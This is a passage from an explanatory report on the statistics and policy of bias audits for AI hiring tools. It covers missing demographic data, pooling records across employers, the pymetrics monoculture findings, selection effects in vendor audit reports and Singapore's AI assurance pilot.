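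The law requires disclosure of the date when the employer started using the tool, but this date was missing for 86% of the audits, and the job was missing for 62%. In some tables, the selection rates did not match the applicant numbers. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

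The study may have missed audits that were hard to find, and it covers less than two years. But its main criticism is that the published reports it did find leave out information, and finding more reports would not supply that information.

### Calculating bounds for missing data

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. When an audit leaves these people out of the calculation, its published ratio is correct for all applicants only if the unknown members of each group were selected at the same rate as the known members, or if any differences happen to cancel out.

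Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratio could move if this assumption is wrong. Let a group have n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and let x be the number of applicants with no recorded group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all. It is highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all. The true rate must therefore satisfy

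s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

Dividing both ends by the highest group's selection rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

For example, if the tool selected 90 of a group's 200 known applicants and the top group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 45%/50%, or 0.90. If another 100 applicants have no recorded group, the group's lowest possible rate is 90/300, or 30%, and its highest is 190/300, or about 63%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. At the upper end, this group would become the comparison group, and the old top group's ratio would be 0.79.

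The auditor can narrow the range with more information or stronger assumptions:

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 100 applicants | Group's possible selection rate | Possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% to 63% | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| The tool selected 45 of them | 35% to 55% | 0.71 to 1.10 |
| 20 of them belong to the group | 41% to 50% | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| 20 belong to the group, and the tool selected 9 of those | 45% | 0.90 |

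The second row requires no new data, since an employer usually knows whether the tool selected an applicant even if it does not know the applicant's race. The third row would be reasonable if the group made up 20% of the known applicants and applicants of every race were equally likely to leave the question blank. The last row gives the published ratio.

Across the New York audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Assuming that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones reduced the share to 28%. Both figures count worst-case bounds, so neither estimates how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The first assumes an extreme case that is unlikely for any one group and impossible for all of them at once. The second still allows for the tool having rejected every member of the group among the unknown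 applicants.

The bounds can also be too narrow, because they keep the top group's rate fixed. Suppose the top group in the example has only 40 known applicants, 20 of whom the tool selected. If 60 of the unknown applicants are rejected members of the first group and the other 40 are selected members of the top group, the rates become 35% and 75%, and their ratio becomes 0.46.

For very small groups, the bounds are so wide that readers can learn almost nothing from the ratio. The city's CV-screening example has 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The reported ratio for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789, but with complete data it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84. These bounds do not include sampling error, so the auditor should also report a confidence interval.

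### Collecting, protecting or inferring the missing data

The best remedy is to ask more applicants for their race and sex, on a separate form that neither the tool nor the recruiter can see. Some people will still decline, and a new form won't fill gaps in existing records. The EEOC (2026) proposal to end the EEO-1 report and five related reports would also remove one reason for US employers to collect such data in standard categories.

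Privacy measures can make the data less useful even when applicants do answer. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that removing or anonymising information in individual records can greatly increase the error in fairness estimates. One alternative is to give the auditor only group totals, with a little random noise to protect individuals. This works well for large groups. If 390 of 1,000 applicants are selected, changing the count by three barely affects the selection rate, but if seven of 17 are selected, the same change could move the rate from 41% to 24% or 59%.

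Auditors can also infer race or sex from information such as names. This gives every applicant a label, but some labels will be wrong, and random errors tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.60. If software mislabels a random 30% of each group, the selection rate is 44% for applicants labeled white and 36% for those labeled Black. The ratio rises to 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

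Assigning everyone to their most likely group also discards information. If 100 applicants each have a 60% chance of being white and a 40% chance of being Black, this method labels all 100 as white, although about 40 are probably Black. Keeping the probabilities avoids this problem but does not make every comparison reliable. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) treated race as unknown for 30,162 people in a census dataset and estimated it from details such as occupation and region. The best-measured combination of racial comparisons had about 31 times as much variation available for estimating disparities as the worst. An auditor should therefore check inferred labels against a sample of people who stated their own race, and report the error rate for each group.

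New York bans inferred demographic labels, and DCWP tells employers with too little usable data to draw on other employers' records or test data. The ban keeps software's labelling errors out of the tables, but an employer with thousands of unlabelled applications may have to rely on evidence about people other than its own applicants.

The line between historical and test data is not always clear. In 2024 BABL AI audited a plagiarism detector from HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers. It had no self-declared labels, so it used inferred ones, and noted that this probably made the dataset "test data" under the city's rules. If auditors can reclassify records this way, the ban does little to stop them from using inferred labels.

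Test data with self-declared labels avoid missing answers and inference errors, but they cannot show what happened to applicants whose race or sex is missing from the employer's records. To account for those applicants, the most honest option is to report bounds on the disparity, even when the range is too wide to give the client a clear answer.

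## Pooling records from many customers of one product

An employer with too few usable records can sometimes pool them with other employers' records. Suppose 50 employers use the same screening tool and each has 40 Black applicants. If about half of them pass, each employer's selection rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Pooling all 2,000 applicants reduces the standard error to about one point. It is also cheaper, since the vendor often holds the records already and can buy one audit for all its customers. But an average over 50 employers may not describe any one of them.

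### What New York allows

*§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, in the Rules of the City of New York, lets an auditor combine records from any number of employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it gave the auditor records from its own use, or if it has never used the tool. An employment agency that has six months of records, but too few for an audit of its own, can therefore add them to a pool. An employer with three years of adequate records can have them audited alone or in a pool, but it cannot use test data.

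The rule sets no minimum number of records that an employer must contribute. An employer that supplies 200 of the 100,000 records in a pool can post the pooled ratios, although its own applicants barely affect them. DCWP says the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of position, so a bank and a warehouse company could share an audit. Shared audits may explain why some employers' reports have identical results.

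*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* gives the city's example of a CV-screening tool, which concerns an employer with a single job posting. The vendor sends the auditor records from several employers, and the auditor puts all 2,571 applicants whose race and sex are known into one set of tables, with no breakdown by job or employer.

By contrast, the federal Uniform Guidelines tell employers to keep information on adverse impact "for each job" (EEOC, *§ 1607.15 Documentation of impact and validity evidence*, 2016). If an employer has made too few selections in a job to judge adverse impact, it should keep collecting information on that job until it has enough. Employers that group jobs to study whether a test predicts performance should also justify the grouping. The same requirement would make sense for pooled bias audits. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says its planned rescission of the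 Guidelines would not change how other agencies apply them.

### How pooling can hide bias

Suppose an auditor combines the records of two jobs that use the same tool:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Job B | 130 of 200 (65%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.69 |
| Both jobs | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.91 |

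The pooled ratio is well above 0.8, and the pooled gap is not statistically significant. But in job B the ratio is well below 0.8, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 audits. In the pooled data, Black applicants' better results in job A cancel out most of the gap in job B, but they don't help the people the tool rejected for job B. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

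### How pooling can create the appearance of bias

Now suppose that one job accepts 80% of applicants from every group and another accepts 20%. Group 1 mostly applies for the easier job and group 2 for the harder one:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job that accepts 80% | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Job that accepts 20% | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| Both jobs | 260 of 400 (65%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

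The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although the tool treats the groups identically in each job. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are separated. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a well-known real case. In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, for a ratio just below 0.8. Yet most of the departments in the paper's example admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied in larger numbers to departments that rejected most applicants.

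However, the job-level figures are not always the right ones to use. If a recruitment platform suggests vacancies to its users and steers group 2 towards the harder job, it has helped to cause the pooled gap, and an auditor who compares people only within each job will miss this. The auditor should therefore find out how people came to apply for each job before dismissing a pooled gap as an artefact.

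Pooling can distort the results even more for tools that give scores, because New York's scoring rate depends on the median of the full sample. Suppose all applicants for one job score between 60 and 80 and all applicants for another score between 20 and 40, because the two employers' models use the scale differently. With 400 applicants for each job, the median falls between the two ranges, so every applicant for the first job counts as a high scorer and nobody else does. If the groups apply in the same proportions as before, their scoring rates are 75% and 25%, and the impact ratio of 0.33 reflects only which job people applied for. An auditor can avoid the problem by using a separate median for each job.

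### Stratified averages

A stratified analysis compares the groups within each job and then averages the comparisons. The most common method is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. For each job, let a be the number of Black applicants who pass and b the number who fail, let c and d be the same numbers for white applicants, and let n be the total. The average across jobs is

OR = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n),

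where Σ means adding up the results for all the jobs.

The odds of passing are the number who pass divided by the number who fail, so an odds ratio is not an impact ratio, and the four-fifths rule does not apply to it. A value of 1 means the groups have equal odds. The formula gives exactly 1 for the two jobs that accept 80% and 20% of everyone, so it removes the false disparity.

It works less well for jobs A and B. Their separate odds ratios are

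job A: (120 × 100) / (80 × 100) = 1.5

job B: (90 × 70) / (110 × 130) ≈ 0.44,

and the Mantel–Haenszel average is

(30 + 15.75) / (20 + 35.75) ≈ 0.82.

The average suggests a mild disadvantage for Black applicants, which is wrong for both jobs. Applying the same weights to selection rates instead of odds gives a ratio of 0.91, the same as simple pooling. Stratifying corrects for differences in where people apply, but opposite disparities can still cancel out.

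The auditor therefore also needs to test whether the jobs differ from each other. With two jobs, a simple test takes the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds ratios and divides it by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of the eight counts:

z = (ln 1.5 − ln 0.44) / √(1/120 + 1/80 + 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/90 + 1/110 + 1/130 + 1/70) ≈ 4.3.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about twice in 100,000 audits. With more jobs, the auditor can calculate

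Q = Σ(ln ORᵢ − m)² / vᵢ,

where ORᵢ is one job's odds ratio, vᵢ is the sum of 1 divided by each of that job's four counts, and m is the average of the logarithms, weighted by 1/vᵢ. If all the jobs have the same true odds ratio, Q should be close to the number of jobs minus one. For jobs A and B it is about 18, when it should be about 1.

If the jobs clearly differ, the auditor should report them separately instead of giving one number for the product. A nonsignificant result is harder to interpret because a test on many small jobs can easily miss real differences.

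### Partial pooling for small jobs

Separate figures for each job bring back the problem that pooling was meant to solve, since many jobs have only a few applicants from some groups. Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each job's result towards the average for all jobs, and moves it further when the job has less data:

estimated gap = w × the job's own gap + (1 − w) × the average gap.

The weight w is t² / (t² + v), where t is the standard deviation of the true gaps across jobs and v is the square of the standard error of the job's own gap. The auditor estimates t from all the jobs together.

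Suppose the average gap between white and Black applicants is 2 percentage points, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points across jobs. Two jobs each have an observed gap of 20 points, with selection rates near 50%. If the first job has 20 applicants from each group, its observed gap gets a weight of 0.09, and its estimated gap is 3.6 points. If the second has 1,000 from each group, its observed gap gets a weight of 0.83, and its estimated gap is 17 points.

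*SureMap* (2024) develops a more elaborate method of this kind for several clients of one model to use together. Clients who refuse to share their data may still agree to share summary statistics, and the method needs only each group's average result and size, and an estimate of how much individual results vary. It can also be extended to overlapping groups, such as all women and women in their forties.

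Partial pooling usually makes estimates for small groups more accurate on average, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual job. If the small job in the example really has a 20-point gap, the 3.6-point estimate misses most of it. A small employer that discriminates would look fairer than it is, because its estimate would be pulled toward its competitors' better records. The auditor should publish the job's own figures and confidence interval next to the adjusted estimate, and pool only jobs that are reasonably similar.

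### What 4.2 million pymetrics applications showed

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used real records to measure how much pooling hides. They obtained data from pymetrics, which screens applicants with short games, on 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not edit or veto the findings.

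For each position, a model scored applicants' game results between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, and every other group's was also above 0.8. Pymetrics' own researchers had published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

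The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant:

| Group | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
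| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Black applicants sent an unusually large share of their applications to the positions with adverse impact on them, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. (Stanford HAI gives the figure as 26% of Black applicants, but that is the share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

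Differences between men and women were much rarer, with only 17 positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men. The results were again worse when race and sex were combined. Although only 56 positions showed adverse impact on Black women, half of the Black women in the data had applied to at least one of them.

An auditor might hope to solve the problem by pooling only similar jobs. The results for Black applicants suggest that broad occupational groups are not similar enough:

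| Occupation | Average impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 2 |

The average was below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematics, the average was just above 0.8, but one position in six showed adverse impact.

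These findings do not contradict the university team's earlier audit of pymetrics, which covered only the company's checks before release.

### How reliable the position-level results are

**Multiple tests.** Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

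p ≤ (k / m) × 0.05,

where m is the number of tests. The k results up to that rank then count as significant. With 1,000 tests, the 100th smallest p-value could be as high as 0.5%, whereas the Bonferroni correction would require every p-value to be below 0.005%. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, here to 5%, which makes more sense for an auditor looking for positions to investigate.

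The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may still matter for law enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate a particular employer. Even the corrected number may be somewhat high, because the correction does not account for comparison groups that ranked highest by chance.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so some may have contributed almost no usable data. The researchers did not infer race, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. The 10.6% is therefore a share of only 772 of the 1,746 positions. If none of the other 974 had adverse impact on Black applicants, the share of all positions would be 4.7%.

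The researchers expect they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants in positions with too little data or those who did not state their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but complete data could raise or lower the ratio in any one position.

The newest records are four years old, and all predate enforcement of New York's law. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022. The results are good evidence that pooled figures can hide disparities between positions, but they are poor evidence about the product's current models and may not apply to tools that screen CVs.

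The researchers also did not know how employers used the recommendations. Some clients received three or five categories instead of two, and a recruiter could have considered someone the model rejected. The researchers think recruiters were unlikely to do this because positions received an average of 2,404 applications each.

The results do not show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Stanford HAI's statement that the tools "increase racial bias" goes beyond the evidence, since the study did not compare them with the recruiters or tests employers would otherwise have used.

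### The same people rejected everywhere

Records from several customers can also show whether the same vendor's models rejected the same people at different employers. No employer could find this in its own data, which only covers its own applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposed that when employers' systems share components, more people will be rejected by all of them. This could happen even if rejection rates were the same for every racial group, in which case impact ratios would not detect it.

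To measure it, Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people rejected everywhere with the share they would expect if the decisions were independent. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the expected probability of being rejected by all of them is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

If four positions each reject half their applicants and the decisions are independent, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected every time. The pymetrics models rejected an average of only 41.8% of applicants, yet 10% of the people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. The rate of total rejection was higher than independent decisions would produce for every number of applications the researchers examined, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance.

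Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were rejected for all ten. This figure needs more caution because the group is much smaller than the nearly 36,000 people who made four applications. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so their records could not show repeated rejection.

Part of the explanation is that Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period. Also, 42 models scored applicants for more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model on the same game results got the same score. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the effect must come from different models that scored people similarly.

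Shared software is only one possible reason that several employers reject the same applicants. Recruiters who never spoke to each other would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so their decisions would not be statistically independent. Because the study has no measure of applicants' ability, it cannot separate reasonable agreement about weak candidates from a mistake that several employers repeat.

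### The comparison with 108 large US firms

The researchers tried to address this by analysing another dataset. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones led to a callback. Some of the companies probably used algorithms, but they are unlikely to have shared one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs with the same name and other personal characteristics as one applicant, and compared the share who got no callbacks with the share expected from independent decisions:

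| Applications per fictitious person | Fictitious people | Expected share with no callbacks | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The differences were no larger than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by one vendor.

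The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed the CVs to be about equally appealing. Employers then have little reason to reject the same applicants, so their decisions should look independent whatever screening they use. Real applicants differ far more. The firms' vacancies were also all entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people worldwide for positions up to director. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through several employers that use different vendors.

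A simulation gives more useful evidence about the pymetrics models. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was rejected by all of them. Because people apply for only some jobs, the researchers also drew models at random from a narrower set for each person, which included the models that had assessed that person and any others that had an applicant in common with those models. People would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

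An auditor with access to a vendor's models could repeat this test without tracing anyone's real applications across employers. The auditor would need one set of applicants' inputs and permission to run them through each client's model. Group totals are enough for partial pooling but not for this test, because they do not show whether two employers rejected the same person. Where clients set their own cut-off scores, the auditor should apply those instead of 0.5, since a score that narrowly passes at one employer could be too low at another.

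## Generalising from an auditing firm's past clients

An auditor can pool applicants' records when several employers use the same product. An auditing firm's clients usually have different products, tested on different data, so the firm cannot merge their records. It can still compare the audits. After 50 audits, the firm knows which faults recur and which tests find them, but not how common bias is among products it has never tested.

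### What a firm can learn from its clients

*What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) describes two audits by BNH.AI, a US law firm specialising in AI. One product detected faked videos and the other found names in text. The products had little in common, but in both audits the test data lacked the demographic labels the auditors needed. In a faked video, the face and body can come from people of different groups, so each needs its own label. Two audits are too few to show what share of products have this problem, but even one is enough to prove that it can happen, so an auditor of a similar product should ask about labels before agreeing a price.

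Hall also warns about "screenout", in which disabled people cannot use a hiring system at all, for example because they cannot see the screen. An auditor who compares only the people who completed an application will miss this. A firm that has seen it once can add a check for it to every later audit.

A firm's files can also show which tests are worth running. Suppose that in 40 audits, the firm found 12 faults by swapping names on CVs, but had also found 11 of them by comparing selection rates. Testing with screen-reader software revealed only four faults, but no other test found them. The screen-reader test therefore adds more to the audits than swapping names does, even though it finds fewer faults.

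An auditing firm that estimates repair costs from past clients should record abandoned repairs as well as completed ones. If six clients each spent about $20,000 fixing a fault and four others withdrew their products because the repair looked too expensive, an estimate of $20,000 is too low for the next client's budget.

Past audits can suggest why products fail, but only if the firm also looks at the clients that passed. Suppose eight of ten failing products use the same supplier's language model. If 32 of the firm's 40 passing products also use it, the model is equally common in both groups, at 80%, so its frequency among the failures is no reason to blame it. The testing firm Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts in different systems, depending on prompt structure and subject matter. An auditing firm can test whether the prompt is responsible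 by changing it in one product and keeping everything else the same.

### Warden AI's 2025 report

Warden AI, which audits hiring software, has used audit results to describe a whole market. Its *State of AI Bias in TA Report 2025* (TA is talent acquisition, or recruitment) draws on more than 150 audits and over a million test samples. The firm reports that 85% of the systems met "accepted fairness thresholds" and that AI can be up to 45% fairer than people. According to HRreview's *AI hiring tools outperform humans on fairness metrics, study shows*, 95% of the systems also gave consistent results when testers changed names and other signs of group membership.

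The systems were not a random sample. Warden AI's chief executive, Jeff Pole, said in the podcast episode *Bias* (Sowash, 2025) that the audits came from customers who shared their data and from what the firm could find online. Most of its customers are vendors. A system could therefore enter the sample only if somebody had commissioned an audit and then agreed to share or publish it.

Repeat audits could distort the figures further. The OECD's *Warden AI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes a service that audits products continuously, and the recruitment software company Classet says that Warden AI audits its product every month. Suppose a firm has ten clients, each with one product, and two of the products are biased. If it audits the eight sound products monthly for a year and the two biased ones once each, only 2 of its 98 audits (2%) find bias, although 20% of the products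 are biased. Warden AI's executive summary gives the number of audits but the percentage of systems, and does not explain how repeat audits were counted.

The summary does not give a number for the threshold either. Pole said the firm used impact ratios, for which the usual threshold is 0.8, and that a system failed if any protected group fell below the threshold. He also said that 95% of the audits covered only sex and race. A system that rejected every applicant over 50 could therefore be among the 85% that passed. In the same interview, Pole discussed *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software in which age and disability are both at issue.

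By contrast, 53% of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures could be correct, because a firm that tests larger samples or fewer groups will find fewer ratios that are low by chance.

### Whether AI is fairer than people

To compare AI with people, Warden AI combined academic and industry studies of human bias and converted their results into similar measures. eCommerceNews Australia's *AI hiring tools judged fairer than humans, boosting diversity* (2025) reports an average "fairness score", analogous to an impact ratio, of 0.94 for AI and 0.67 for people.

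The same percentage-point gap in selection rates gives a lower ratio when fewer people are selected, so these averages could differ this much even if people and AI had the same gap. If recruiters call back 9% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the gap is three points and the ratio is 0.67. An audit that counts everyone who scores above the median as selected might find rates of 50% and 47%, which is also a three-point gap, but the ratio is 0.94. Comparing the ratios is informative only if the tools and the people were choosing a similar share of similar applicants.

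A better study would give the same applications to the software and to experienced recruiters and ask each to choose the same number of applicants. It would also test recruiters who can see the software's scores, since many employers use the two together. Warden AI's comparison is a reason to run such a study and a fair reminder that the people used instead of biased software may also be biased, but it is weak evidence that replacing a particular employer's recruiters with software would make hiring fairer.

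Warden AI also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells audits mainly to vendors and promises them in its OECD catalogue entry that they will "win more deals, faster". Findem, a vendor that contributed to the report, used the results to promote AI recruitment in *The data is in*, an article by its marketing director (Belisle, 2025). In UNLEASH's *‘Fear is slowing AI adoption’ Warden AI says*, Pole argued that AI can deliver better outcomes when people use it properly. The firm's customers benefit from the headline, and a 15% failure rate is also good for a company that sells audits. These interests do not make the figures wrong, but they are why readers need the method in enough detail to check it.

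### Which vendors commission audits

Even an auditor with no stake in the result would have trouble estimating the market's failure rate from its clients. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 hiring tools on the market would fail an audit. The makers of the 600 sound tools expect good results, and 20% of them commission an audit, compared with 5% of the makers of the 400 failing tools. The firm audits 120 sound tools and 20 failing ones, so 20 of its 140 clients fail, or 14%. Every audit is accurate, but its clients' failure rate is about a third of the market's.

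In general, if p is the share of all tools that would fail, f the share of failing tools that get an audit and s the share of sound tools that do, the failure rate among audited tools is

p × f / [p × f + (1 − p) × s].

An auditor knows the result of this formula but not f or s. A failure rate of 15% among clients is compatible with very different markets:

| How often makers of failing tools commission audits, compared with makers of sound tools | Share of all tools that would fail |
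|---|---|
| Twice as often | 8% |
| Equally often | 15% |
| Half as often | 26% |
| A quarter as often | 41% |
| A tenth as often | 64% |

The first row is possible if vendors mostly seek audits after complaints. A law requiring every vendor to be audited would bring the two rates together, but New York's law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them.

Publication adds a second filter. If 108 of the 120 sound clients share their results but only 10 of the 20 failing clients do, the failure rate in the shared audits drops from 14% to 8%. The rate can also drop if vendors repair a product and share only the final audit. A firm can measure both effects from its own files by counting first audits separately and recording how many clients refused to share. It can also record which vendors asked for a quote but did not go ahead, though it will not know how their products would have done.

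### Rates from a few clients

Selection would be a problem even with thousands of clients, but most firms also have too few of any one kind. Suppose a firm has audited 20 speech recognition products and none failed. If the true failure rate is p, and the clients are a random sample, the probability of this is

(1 − p)²⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 14%. So even if one speech product in seven were biased, a firm would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 20 audits. The firm would need 59 clients without a failure to bring the upper limit on p down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

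Three failures among the 20 clients give an observed rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. If the same rate were observed across 150 separate products, the interval would be roughly 9% to 21%. If the 150 audits covered only 20 products, they tell the firm little more about the market than 20 audits would, because repeated tests of one product tend to give the same result.

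None of these intervals accounts for the fact that the clients chose to be audited. If 40% of the tools on the market fail, a random sample of 60 would usually give an estimate between 28% and 52%. That range is wide but centred on the true failure rate. A sample of 150 self-selected clients could give a narrower range centred on the wrong rate.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore has tried to collect what auditors learn from their work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project that paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed products using language models. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the government agency behind the red-teaming challenge. The products included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and a bank's email generator. The foundation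 and IMDA did not ask to see the test results. They published case studies of how the participants chose risks, designed tests and dealt with difficulties, and let some organisations remain unnamed.

Bias was a fairly small part of the project. Inaccurate output was a priority for at least 15 of the 17 products, and unfair bias for at least five. The clearest bias audit was of a candidate-screening tool from MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the testing firm Fairly AI made artificial candidate profiles that varied by sex, race and both together, then calculated impact ratios. Testers also checked a Malaysian customer-service chatbot for answers that might offend racial or religious groups, a risk that could count as either bias or unsafe content.

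The practical lessons also apply to bias audits. Finding or creating suitable test data was hard for 13 of the 17 products, and confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties for five. Many tests took the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. These figures would help a new client plan an audit, but they do not include the work of making repairs.

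Most testers used a few hundred test cases, which may be enough to find invented facts but is a small sample for comparing groups. With 150 people in each of two groups and selection rates near 50%, a gap must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. A bias auditor who used a sample of the usual size could miss a serious disparity.

Testers also learned to check the steps inside a product. For the hospital's tool, the testing firm Softserve compared the facts the language model extracted with a correct list, then checked separately whether those facts led to the right recommendation under medical guidelines. An auditor could do the same with a hiring tool that summarises interviews before scoring them. If the summaries leave out more of one group's qualifications than another's, changing the scoring formula will not fix the cause.

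Claims that firms publish from experience still need checking. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. By the same calculation as for the speech clients, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

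IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with a permanent programme in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, but does not lead to regulatory approval. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay confidential to the client and the tester, and participants publish limited details, such as the risks, measures, thresholds and effort involved. Unfair treatment is one of several optional considerations.

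Applicants must also contribute new knowledge, for example about a type of product or risk that the pilot did not cover. This is a sensible way to find new failure types, but it makes the participants even less typical of the market. Readers could therefore infer little about the market from a sandbox pass rate, even if the foundation published one.

### An early comparison across vendors

Researchers can compare vendors directly when anyone can buy access to the products. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used an existing collection of results from commercial services run on the same 11 datasets each year from 2020 to 2022. The tasks were recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Each task had three competing services, from companies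 including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Baidu.

Because every service had received the same inputs, the researchers could count how often all three were wrong about the same one. They compared this with the rate that independent mistakes would produce, as Bommasani and colleagues later did with the pymetrics rejections:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
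|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAF-DB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Chinese takeaway reviews (Waimai) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The observed rate was higher than expected on all 11 datasets. If all three services misunderstand someone, that person cannot solve the problem by switching vendors, and an auditor who tests one product at a time would not discover that all three fail the same person.

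Improvements to one service rarely helped with these shared failures. Between 2020 and 2021, the error rate of Amazon's service on the takeaway reviews fell by about 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 mistakes that the other two services also made, but made 78 new mistakes on reviews that the other two already got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not change.

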